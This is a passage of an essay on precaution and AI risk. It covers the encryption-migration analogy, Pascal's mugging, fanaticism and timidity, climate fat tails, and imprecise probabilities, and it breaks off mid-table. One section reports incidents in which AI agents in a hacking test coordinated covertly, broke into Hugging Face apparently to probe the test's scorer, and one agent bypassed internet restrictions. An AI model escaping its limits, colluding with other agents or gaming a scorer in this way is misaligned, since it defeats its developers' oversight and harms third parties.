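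People who cite the migration to new encryption in support of slowing AI are comparing two different kinds of precaution, which is probably the most important difference between the two cases. The quantum counterpart of an AI slowdown would be a limit on building quantum computers, which the official migration deadlines do not include. The AI counterpart of new encryption would be a measure that makes society harder to damage while AI development continues, such as fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

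On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had earlier criticised people who called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. He presumably thinks either that the evidence is now better or that his own proposal isn't extreme.

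The steps require very different sacrifices. Using evaluators means paying salaries and giving up some commercial secrecy, while slowing AI development means forgoing whatever AI would have achieved in the meantime. On Bostrom's figures, a year's delay may have to lower the risk of extinction by as much as 0.8 percentage points to make up for that loss.

A company that slows down alone also loses customers to its rivals. The loss is large for the company but much smaller for society, because the customers still get a product. Companies may therefore exaggerate how much a general slowdown would harm everyone else.

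### Harm under way and harm beyond repair

Replacing vulnerable encryption is urgent partly because attackers may already be recording encrypted data to decrypt later. The IEEE Computer Society describes readiness as "partially retroactive" because long-lived secrets have been at risk for years. AI may make old recordings more useful, because a model can predict which ones are worth decrypting before anyone can decrypt them.

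This point persuades even people who expect a CRQC to be a long way off. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, published by the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, says that people often exaggerate how soon one will arrive and overlook the risks of changing too early. It still recommends adopting post-quantum encryption immediately for data that must stay secret for decades, because it assumes that attackers are already recording traffic.

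AI already causes harm too, as the *Nature* editors stressed, but biased decisions and lost jobs aren't early stages of extinction, whereas recording an encrypted message is the first step in stealing its contents. The closest parallel is an irreversible decision, such as releasing a model openly. The company can't recall the copies, just as a hospital can't recall a message that somebody has recorded. If people later learn how to make that model dangerous, the exposure will date from the release. For today's models, this is a much weaker reason to act quickly, because nobody has shown that they could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

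The AI argument is stronger when it comes to recovery. *Quantum Y2K* warns that the world's financial system could collapse if quantum computers became practical before we were prepared. That would be a disaster, but people would survive to rebuild the system.

Waiting is harder to justify when a victim could not recover from an attack. Suppose a firm can replace its signatures now for 5 million dollars, or wait until an attacker first forges one. If it waits and a CRQC arrives, the forgery costs 2 million dollars and the firm must still pay the 5 million. Replacing the signatures now is cheaper only if the probability of a CRQC is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the first forgery would instead destroy the firm, at a loss of 1 billion dollars, the threshold is 0.5 per cent.

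Price similarly observes that we can't rely on trial and error to learn about new risks. This is literally true of extinction, but less true of smaller AI disasters, which could kill many people and still leave governments able to respond.

### Warning signs

Anyone can follow the published progress of quantum hardware, but the most advanced machine may not be public. Inside Quantum Technology's *Thwarting the Post-Quantum Encryption Apocalypse* quotes Brian LaMacchia, who worked on post-quantum cryptography at Microsoft. He expected a government with a large lead to keep it secret, as the Allies did when they broke the German Enigma cipher. A reader of Aaronson's blog adds that the owner of such a machine would act only sparingly on what it learned, so that its targets would not notice and change their encryption.

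With AI, some of the warnings are public, but people disagree about what they mean. One came in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the following month. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 of them, supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

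So AI agents can break into a real company against their developer's wishes, and can organise themselves in large numbers to do it. This no longer happens only in fiction. But METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. Breaking in was a bad way to pursue that narrow goal, but it is far from trying to get rid of humanity or being able to. The 2023 study's participants were looking for evidence that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and also avoid being shut down, and a break-in is at most part of that evidence.

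How far the incident should change an estimate of extinction depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose somebody began at 1 per cent and thinks such a break-in was twice as likely in the dangerous world. The new estimate is

**(0.01 × 2) / (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.0198**

or about 2 per cent. If the break-in was ten times as likely, the estimate rises to about 9 per cent. The smaller ratio seems easier to defend, because people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology also expect accidents, including serious ones.

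They also expect institutions to learn from the accidents, but the evidence is mixed. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in another training run got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The company responded both times, but its first response didn't prevent a second failure.

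Nielsen accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of earlier inventions, but he doubts it will work for much longer. He expects AI to bring mostly benefits in the near future, so people who worry about it will keep seeming wrong. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert on explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The story shows that experts can miss a sudden change, but it doesn't help identify which of today's sceptics are making Leahy's mistake.

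### Acting alone, and the reasons for racing

A hospital that installs new encryption gets most of the benefit itself, whatever other hospitals do. But its software suppliers and the people it exchanges messages with need to support the same methods. De Jong points out that some organisations lack the resources to migrate and will have to depend on others to protect them.

An AI company or country that stops building dangerous systems is still exposed to those that others build. Research is different because anyone can use the results. Shulman and Thornley's package passes their test even when only American lives are counted, although the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. The US government could therefore justify paying for it without a treaty.

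A slowdown by one company may achieve very little if competitors take its place. One reader of Aaronson's blog thinks companies are unlikely to agree on a slowdown, because investors fund them in the expectation of continued progress, researchers leave companies that fall behind, and nobody can verify whether a rival has slowed down. The reader would rather have governments limit computing power, since the necessary chips come from only a few places. Such a limit would still need the cooperation of several countries.

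Quantum companies are also racing, and in April 2026 Aaronson compared their reasons with those of AI companies. He reports that the quantum companies have no plans to slow down to give cybersecurity time to adapt. They reason as follows:

- Somebody will build a CRQC sooner or later, if only because scientists want quantum computers for chemistry and materials science.
- It is better for mostly American companies to do so in the open than for Chinese or Russian intelligence to do so in secret.
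- Experts have been warning about encryption for years, and the people who have ignored them will wake up only when they see a dramatic achievement. Claude Mythos had just had that effect on people who doubted that AI threatened cybersecurity.

It follows that building a quantum computer as fast as possible is the responsible thing to do. Aaronson asks whether this is "suspiciously self-serving", and whether it reminds his readers of AI companies that have said racing towards dangerous superintelligence is the safest course. He declines to answer, leaving the ethics to his commenters. One of them, writing from Europe, wasn't sure it mattered to Europeans whether America, China or Russia built the computer first.

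A self-serving argument can still be right, and this one is stronger for quantum computing than for AI. If a hostile government is already ahead in secret, a faster public programme doesn't make secrets readable any earlier, and it might persuade people to migrate to new encryption sooner. If no such secret programme exists, each year the companies cut from development time adds a year of exposure under Mosca's inequality. Either way, an organisation that acts late can install quantum-resistant encryption that already exists. People alarmed by a demonstration of dangerous superintelligence would have no finished remedy, and the demonstration might itself be the disaster.

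### How much the analogy can support

The encryption case refutes one common reason for doing nothing about AI, which is that a catastrophe probably won't happen. Aaronson doesn't claim to know that a CRQC will arrive within a few years, or at all, but he told a reader that the risk is "more than clear enough" to justify switching to quantum-resistant encryption. If it were reasonable to ignore a threat because it probably won't happen, he and the governments that set deadlines for switching would be making an elementary mistake.

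But the analogy can't show that any particular AI precaution is worth taking. That depends on the fourth premise, which in the encryption case rests on facts about encryption, such as a proven attack and a tested replacement. These facts don't make alignment research more effective or reduce the downsides of a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, gives the best reply in favor of precaution. It recalls that on 3 March 2020 Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. The "growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread, while the "base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes so fast and that the worst scenarios needed too many unproven assumptions. The base-raters were following a rule that usually works, but waiting for proof would have meant waiting until the pandemic had arrived. The AI Futures Project concedes that other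 scares came to nothing, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people who are very uncertain stop acting as if they were certain of safety. It adds that even if the danger from AI is 50 years away, some basic preparation now may be worthwhile, as it would have been for antibiotic resistance.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, they say that rules keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies would increase those companies' market power and leave society less resilient. Replacing today's encryption carries a similar risk, because the replacement might itself fail. Their objection is a serious one to strict licensing or a ban on open models, but it has little force against safety research. The AI Futures Project answers that it doesn't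 propose to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and that most attempts at regulation have exempted open projects. Neither answer applies to proposals that do restrict open models.

The two sides agree on many policies, including transparency requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and international cooperation. Most of these policies would let AI development continue, just as new encryption lets quantum computing continue, and the reporting rules would impose a small enough burden to be justified even if the probability of catastrophe is low. Amodei's slower pace of development needs a stronger justification, because its supporters have to estimate how much risk a delay would remove and how many people would die waiting for benefits that AI could have provided.

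## Pascal's mugging and climate tails, where remote outcomes decide everything

Price's rule lowers the bar for action as the possible disaster grows, and the bar can fall almost to zero. A stranger in the street can then justify any precaution as easily as a scientist can, by inventing a large enough loss.

### A stranger asks for five dollars

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a vast number of people. Take 10³⁰ people as an illustrative figure, and suppose you give the threat a credence of 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. The expected loss from refusing is

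**10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives**

The expected loss from refusing is ten billion lives, so handing over the five dollars has the higher expected value. If you cut your credence in the threat by a factor of a thousand, the stranger can cancel the change by threatening a thousand times as many lives.

A natural reply is that bigger claims deserve lower credence. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which Blaise Pascal at first gives this reply. An unarmed mugger offers to return ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will pay at perhaps one in a thousand. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the odds because he doubts that the man has so much money.

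Then the mugger claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal made a mistake, it was giving a probability before he heard how many days the mugger would offer.

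Yudkowsky doubts that credence can always fall fast enough to offset the growing stakes. A standard way to formalise Occam's razor gives lower probability to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer, but some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The threat in Yudkowsky's example involves 3^^^^3 people, in a notation where even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than 7 trillion threes high. Adding one more arrow lengthens the description by one symbol and makes the number vastly larger.

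Readers of his post objected that paying might be just as likely to kill the people as refusing. That objection works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻²⁰ is enough to restore the ten billion expected lives. People keep their word slightly more often than chance, which tips the difference toward paying.

Yudkowsky offered no solution. A person would dismiss the mugger as ridiculous, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI system built to maximise expected value would give in because it had no sense of the ridiculous.

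### The wager and the coin game

The historical Pascal argued that we should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite cost. One standard answer is that many gods are possible, including one who rewards only atheists, and that the infinite rewards are all the same size and cancel out. This answer doesn't apply to the mugging, because its stakes are finite. In Bostrom's version, Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that the deal involves no infinities.

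The mugging also descends from the St Petersburg game, which mathematicians discussed in the early eighteenth century. In its modern form, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles whenever its probability halves, so the expected value is infinite. Yet only about one player in 500 wins more than 1,000 units, and hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play.

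If the prizes are money, the paradox is easy to resolve, since a second million matters less to a player than the first. But it returns if the prizes are something for which each additional unit matters as much as the last. Lives are a plausible example, since the millionth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that any rule allowing us to refuse the mugger while still taking ordinary risks has an unpleasant consequence.

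In their story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, so you keep accepting. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

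There are only three ways to judge the series:

- You can accept every trade, and so prefer an almost worthless ticket to a certain year of life. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that any sure benefit is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough one.
- You can refuse some trade along the way. You would then be giving up an increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. They call this timidity.
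- You can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Your preferences are then intransitive, and a trader could lead you round in a circle and charge you a little at each step.

*Summary*, Francis's short guide to the paper, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party celebrating a lottery win that might come tomorrow.

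Beckstead and Thomas spend little time on intransitivity, so the main responses to the mugging are different ways of being timid or reckless.

### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. If no outcome can be more than 10¹¹ times as important as one life, the mugger's threat against 10³⁰ people counts as 10¹¹ lives at most. At a credence of 10⁻²⁰, the expected loss is a billionth of a life. That is worth about one cent at 10 million dollars a life, so it isn't worth paying the mugger five dollars to avoid it.

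But as an outcome gets close to the limit, further improvements hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second raises the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years but adds one second to the misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the added years of happy life.

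A limit on the total value of the world also makes our duties depend, implausibly, on places we can never reach. If countless people in distant galaxies have already lived wonderful lives, the world may be near its limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would then be a trivial improvement.

The argument for precaution concerns losses, so limiting it requires a floor on how bad outcomes can be as well as a ceiling on how good they can be. With a floor, a disaster that kills a trillion people may be barely worse than one that kills a hundred billion. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a ceiling, because additional bad lives don't seem to become less bad as their number grows.

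They also argue against timidity in general. In their example, a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer can repeat the change, each time multiplying the number of lives saved when the machine works by ten and reducing the number saved when it fails by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and none when it fails.

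Someone who becomes timid at this point would have to say that the final machine is no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 per cent. But then at least one of the engineer's changes was not an improvement, and it is hard to say which.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. It justifies refusing the mugger, because the tiny chance that he is telling the truth counts as zero. Most people probably treat the risk of crossing a road in a similar way.

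A rule that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold has a problem, because anyone can make a probability small by describing an outcome in more detail. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years can be divided into billions of slightly different decades, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. The rule would ignore every one of them, and therefore the whole 50 per cent chance.

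The same thing happens when one risk is spread over many occasions. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a million, and laboratories carry out 100,000 experiments that each have a one in 2 million chance of causing a disaster. The regulator would approve every experiment and accept a total risk of about 5 per cent. The regulator could add the risks together first, but the answer would then depend on whether it added them over a year, a country or a century.

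Beckstead and Thomas fix the first problem with a method they call tail discounting. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into finer descriptions no longer matters, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ranking.

The rule still gives strange results near the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating a single life that is just above it. And a person with a threshold of 0.00001 has to give up a guaranteed benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one, though that chance is barely higher than some the rule excludes.

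For AI, the conclusion would depend almost entirely on the threshold. At one in 100,000, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate for extinction by 2100 would count, but their one-in-a-million estimate for 2030 would not. At 1 per cent, their 2100 estimate would drop out too, while the AI experts' 3 per cent would still count. Nobody has a principled reason for choosing one of these thresholds over the other.

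### Uncertainty about everything else

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to justify refusing the mugger without a probability threshold or a limit on value. He begins with a rule that almost everyone accepts, that it is irrational to choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level.

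This rule seems too weak to be useful. It permits someone to save one life for certain instead of taking a 99 per cent chance of saving a million, because the sure option has the better chance of saving at least one. Tarsney points out that a person who cares about the whole world also cares about the value it already contains. The amount of that value is unknown, and adding this uncertainty to both options can change which one dominates.

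Consider a choice between saving one life for certain and a probability p of saving V lives. Pick any total number T of good lives in the world. Saving one life makes the difference between missing T and reaching it only if the world would otherwise fall exactly one life short. The gamble makes the difference if it pays off and the world would otherwise fall short by any number from 1 to V. The gamble therefore dominates if, for every T,

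**p × (chance of falling 1 to V lives short) ≥ (chance of falling exactly 1 life short)**

and the left side is larger for at least one T.

Suppose you are so uncertain about the world that even the most likely exact total has a probability of only one in a trillion. If extreme totals don't become improbable too quickly, a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives then dominates saving one life, so you must take it. But the mugger's offer, with its 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, fails the condition when T is one more than your most likely total. The right side is then 10⁻¹², and the left side can't exceed 10⁻²⁰, however many lives he promises. You may therefore either pay him or refuse.

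The drawback is that this permission depends on how much you know about distant places. If you were so uncertain that no exact total had a chance above 10⁻²⁵, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives could dominate saving one life. Somebody who takes the size of the universe seriously might be that uncertain. Tarsney accepts that what we know about distant places can change what we ought to do, and he devotes part of the paper to making this seem less odd.

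### Accepting fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, partly by showing that rejecting it has awkward consequences. In his example, a woman refuses long shots when she knows how much value the rest of the world contains. But she doesn't know how many people lived good lives in ancient India, and she is so uncertain that a particular long shot dominates the safe option, so she must choose the long shot. She also knows in advance that if she studied the history and resolved her uncertainty, she would choose the safe option whatever number she discovered.

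Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument and the one about distant galaxies. He finds neither persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism. For example, if you and a friend each hold a ticket for the St Petersburg game, the tickets are equally good before either of you plays. But your prize will be finite, whatever it is, so once you know it you would rather have your friend's unplayed ticket. A fanatic also knows in advance that the facts would change her mind, whatever they turn out to be.

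Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem affects every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected value. They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A person who pays the mugger therefore has to accept Pascal's original wager too, even though the mugging was supposed to work without infinite rewards.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* proposes leaving the argument altogether.

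A 2024 blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set aside without being irrational. Humans managed without it for most of their history. This is a reasonable response to a man claiming magic powers, but a government can't use it to determine whether decision theory already fails at eight billion lives or only at 10³⁰.

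### Correcting the estimate instead of the rule

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts the aim of maximising expected value but thinks people calculate it wrongly. His argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) begins by comparing a new restaurant, with three reviews averaging 5 stars, to an old one, with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more.

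The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula gives the old restaurant 4.70 stars and the new one 3.97, because three reviews aren't enough to move its score far from the average.

Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Before seeing any estimate, we have a prior, a spread of expectations based on how much actions usually achieve. Let the prior be a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates the action's value at e, with an error that also follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of s. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The adjusted value is

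**e / (1 + s²)**

A precise estimate, with s close to 0, survives almost unchanged. But a wild claim usually comes with a wild error. If the true value could easily be 0 or twice the estimate, s is about as large as e, and the adjusted value becomes

**e / (1 + e²)**

The mugger's promise is worth 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and about 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000. Above 1, his promise is worth less as it gets larger. Karnofsky thinks this fits common sense, since a threat to hurt one person is more believable than a threat to hurt a hundred.

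He contrasts this with multiplying a doubtful estimate by a small probability that it is right, such as 0.01 per cent. A mugger can defeat this seemingly cautious adjustment by promising more. Karnofsky also opposes the method in *Probing the Improbable*, which averages over the chance that an argument is flawed.

The result depends on the error growing in step with the estimate. If s stays at 10 however large the estimate e is, the adjusted value is e / 101, which rises without limit as e grows, so the mugger can again succeed by promising a large enough reward.

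It also depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible before any evidence arrives. Suppose instead that one action in a million is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. This prior also has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean close to 0. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely if an action is valuable as if it is worthless would raise the chance that it is valuable to about one in a thousand, and its expected value to about 1. With the bell curve, the adjusted value for a rough estimate of 1,000 was a thousand times smaller than that.

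Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments. He agreed that estimates need adjusting, but thought neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version was the right distribution for the mugging. Karnofsky replied that the logarithmic version was more reasonable than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it. Karnofsky's formula does depend on it, though his general point about rough estimates doesn't.

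For AI, the adjustment depends heavily on which past actions supply the prior. A project that noticeably lowers the chance of extinction would be an extreme outlier among ordinary charitable projects, but might not be among efforts to make dangerous technologies safer. GiveWell admits that such reference classes are debatable and that the adjustment can rarely be calculated properly. In a comment, Amodei compared relying on explicit expected values to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice.

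### When expected climate losses have no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change could raise the same mathematical problem as the mugger's absurd threat. His "dismal theorem" states that the expected loss has no finite value if the probability of extreme warming falls too slowly as the warming gets worse.

Remote outcomes get most of their probability from our uncertainty about how uncertain we are. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve whose centre we know. If we also know the standard deviation, the chance of a value more than 5 standard deviations above the centre is about one in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate the standard deviation from five observations, the chance of a value more than 5 estimated standard deviations above the centre rises to about one in 490, because the true curve may be wider than it looks. At 10 standard deviations, the two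 figures are about one in 10²³ and one in 12,000. Statisticians call a tail that falls this slowly a fat tail.

Scientists are in a similar position with climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. They have limited data, and none from a world that warmed this fast, so they can't confidently rule out very high values.

The expected loss also depends on how fast the loss grows. In the example, going from 10 to 20 estimated standard deviations cuts the probability by a factor of about 30. If the loss doubles with each standard deviation, it grows by a factor of about 1,000 over the same range. More extreme outcomes therefore add more to the expected loss, and the sum grows without limit. The sum also grows without limit in the St Petersburg game, though there each possible prize adds the same amount.

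Weitzman's loss grows this fast because he makes the common assumption that losing a dollar reduces utility more and more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. Strictly, his theorem implies that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to consume a little more in that future.

We can't use an infinite loss to choose between policies, because the break-even probability is zero for every precaution that reduces the danger at all. A carbon tax and planting a single tree would both be justified. Weitzman suggested capping the loss, not spending everything on the climate. The cap would be something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on the cap, and nobody knows how to set that.

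William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He objected that with such a utility function, society would pay any amount to remove a tiny chance of losing all consumption. It would give up nearly everything it has to avert an asteroid with one chance in a trillion trillion of ending civilisation. Nobody behaves this way, and people accept small risks of death every day to save a few minutes. If the worst outcome is terrible but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

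This reply removes the infinity, but if the tail is fat, extreme warming may still account for most of the expected damage even with a finite limit on the loss. A policy based on the most likely warming would then be too weak. Nordhaus's objection is best read as a requirement that analysts state how bad the worst outcome is before letting it decide the policy.

An AI catastrophe meets this requirement if we count only people alive now, because the loss can't exceed about 8 billion lives. The calculation comes closer to Weitzman's when it includes future generations, whose possible numbers have no obvious upper limit.

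### Is the argument about AI a mugging?

Price considers Pascal's mugging as an objection to his own rule. If tiny probabilities matter, a large enough imagined disaster could prohibit almost anything. He calls this a reasonable point, but answers that any practical rule must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they claim for AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny".

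He is right about the published figures. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is more than 30 trillion times the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes case, when it also requires a very small probability. By that standard, neither insuring a house nor funding AI safety in response to a 1 per cent chance of extinction is a Pascal's mugging.

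But Price's answer concerns the probability of catastrophe, and a donor or government needs to know how much a particular action would change that probability, which could be a far smaller number. Tarsney cites a 2013 argument by Bostrom that the future could contain 10⁵² lives, so reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion lives. Anyone who funds a project for that reason is relying on a probability even smaller than the one Pascal gave the mugger.

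Ordinary donations can also have very small effects. Shulman and Thornley's 10-billion-dollar AI programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If it did exactly that, and every dollar contributed equally, a 1,000-dollar gift would lower the risk by about one part in 670 billion. Most thresholds strict enough to rule out the mugger's offer would come close to ruling out that gift, and a threshold of one in a billion would easily rule it out.

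According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry, the case for such work doesn't differ fundamentally from the case for voting. Suppose one vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 300 million people better off by 100 dollars each. The vote is then worth 3,000 dollars to the country on average, although it almost certainly won't change the result, and few people would consider voting for that reason a Pascal's mugging.

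Voting is reasonable because the small probabilities add up. If 10 million people on one side stay at home, their side will probably lose. Similarly, 10 million donors who each give 1,000 dollars can fund the whole AI programme and so achieve its full effect on the risk. But if 10 million people each hand the mugger five dollars, his story is no more likely to be true. If voters and donors each followed a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities, they would repeat the regulator's mistake with the 100,000 experiments.

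The case for the gift doesn't depend on an astronomically large future either. If the catastrophe would kill five billion people, the gift would save about 0.0075 lives in expectation, or one life for every 133,000 dollars. That is much more than the best health charities are thought to need, but far less than the millions of dollars that American agencies will spend to save a life.

The comparison with voting has a weakness, because we know how elections work but not how AI safety grants affect risk. Officials count the votes, close results occur often enough to estimate their frequency, and a vote for a candidate can't reduce that candidate's total. Nobody has a similar record for the grants, and Nielsen fears that some alignment research increases the danger. A donor who can't tell whether 10 billion dollars of such work would lower or raise the risk also can't tell which effect a small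 part of that sum would have.

So the test is whether the whole effort, not one person's share of it, has a realistic chance of making a noticeable difference. An AI safety programme that might cut a 1 per cent risk by a hundredth passes, if there is evidence that the research works. A project fails if its supporters can say only that its chance of helping isn't zero and that 10⁵² lives are at stake, which is the argument Pascal's mugger makes.

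## Choosing without a trusted probability

Even when a precaution has a realistic chance of making a difference, it can be hard to judge whether it is worth taking, because credible estimates of p may fall on both sides of the break-even probability.

A hypothetical government is deciding whether to delay the most advanced AI development by a year. All the numbers here are illustrative. The delay would reduce welfare by 10 units, a catastrophe would reduce it by 1,000, and the delay would remove a tenth of the risk. The break-even probability is therefore 10 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 10 per cent. The government's advisers have read the forecasts and agree only that p is between 0.1 and 20 per cent.

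At 20 per cent, the delay prevents an expected loss of 20 units at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 10. At 0.1 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 0.1 units at the same cost, for a net loss of 9.9. Expected value therefore favours the delay at one end of the range and opposes it at the other. The government can't avoid choosing, because, as Price points out, doing nothing is one of the options.

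### Credences without a single number

On the standard theory of credence, a person's degree of belief is always an exact probability. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, describe a case that makes this seem odd. Somebody is about to throw an unfamiliar, strangely shaped object with sides marked A and B, and you have to say how strongly you believe it will land on A. You might say 50 per cent, as you would for a coin you had tossed ten thousand times, even though you have far more evidence about the coin.

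An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the coin, the set might contain only 50 per cent, and for the strange object, everything from 20 to 80 per cent. We can picture the set as a committee whose members each hold an exact credence, with the person holding only the opinions that all the members share. In the delay example, the members agree that a catastrophe is less likely than not, but they disagree about whether its probability is above 10 per cent, which is what the government needs to know.

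The government could average the range, but the result depends on how it weights the values. If it treats every value between 0.1 and 20 per cent as equally likely, the average is 10.05 per cent and the delay gains 0.05 units. But the top of the range is 200 times the bottom, so the government might as reasonably give equal weight to each factor of ten, so that 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as 1 to 10 per cent. The average is then about 3.8 per cent and the delay loses 6.2 units. Defenders of exact credences reply that anyone who acts is already weighting the range somehow and should do so openly. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which weights to use, and people who disagreed about p will disagree about those too.

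Even a range of probabilities may imply more knowledge than we have. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts from the 6.25 per cent probability of doom in *AI Survival Stories*, which comes from giving each of four survival stories an even chance. If there are four more stories that nobody has thought of, also with even chances, the probability falls to 0.39 per cent.

Grossi can also raise the figure without new evidence. Some methods of overseeing powerful AI would use AI, so they would fail if that AI were misaligned. If half of all oversight methods depend on aligned AI in this way, doom rises to 9.4 per cent. If a third depend on aligned AI and another third on a successful research ban, it rises to 10.4 per cent. Someone with no idea how likely each story is could therefore reach a figure on either side of the government's 10 per cent threshold.

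Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the risk a number or a range, only a probability that depends on an assumption about the unknown stories. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar difficulty by combining imagined scenarios with quantitative risk analysis. This approach could identify some of the unknown stories, but nobody could tell when the list was complete.

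### Three rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose the government accepts its advisers' range anyway. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with an imprecise credence, and two of them use the figures in this table. Regret here means how much worse an option does than the best option at the same probability.

| | Expected loss if p is 0.1% | Expected loss if p is 20% | Largest expected loss | Largest regret |
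|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.9 | 190 | 190 | 9.9 |
| No delay | 1 | 200 | 200 | 10 |

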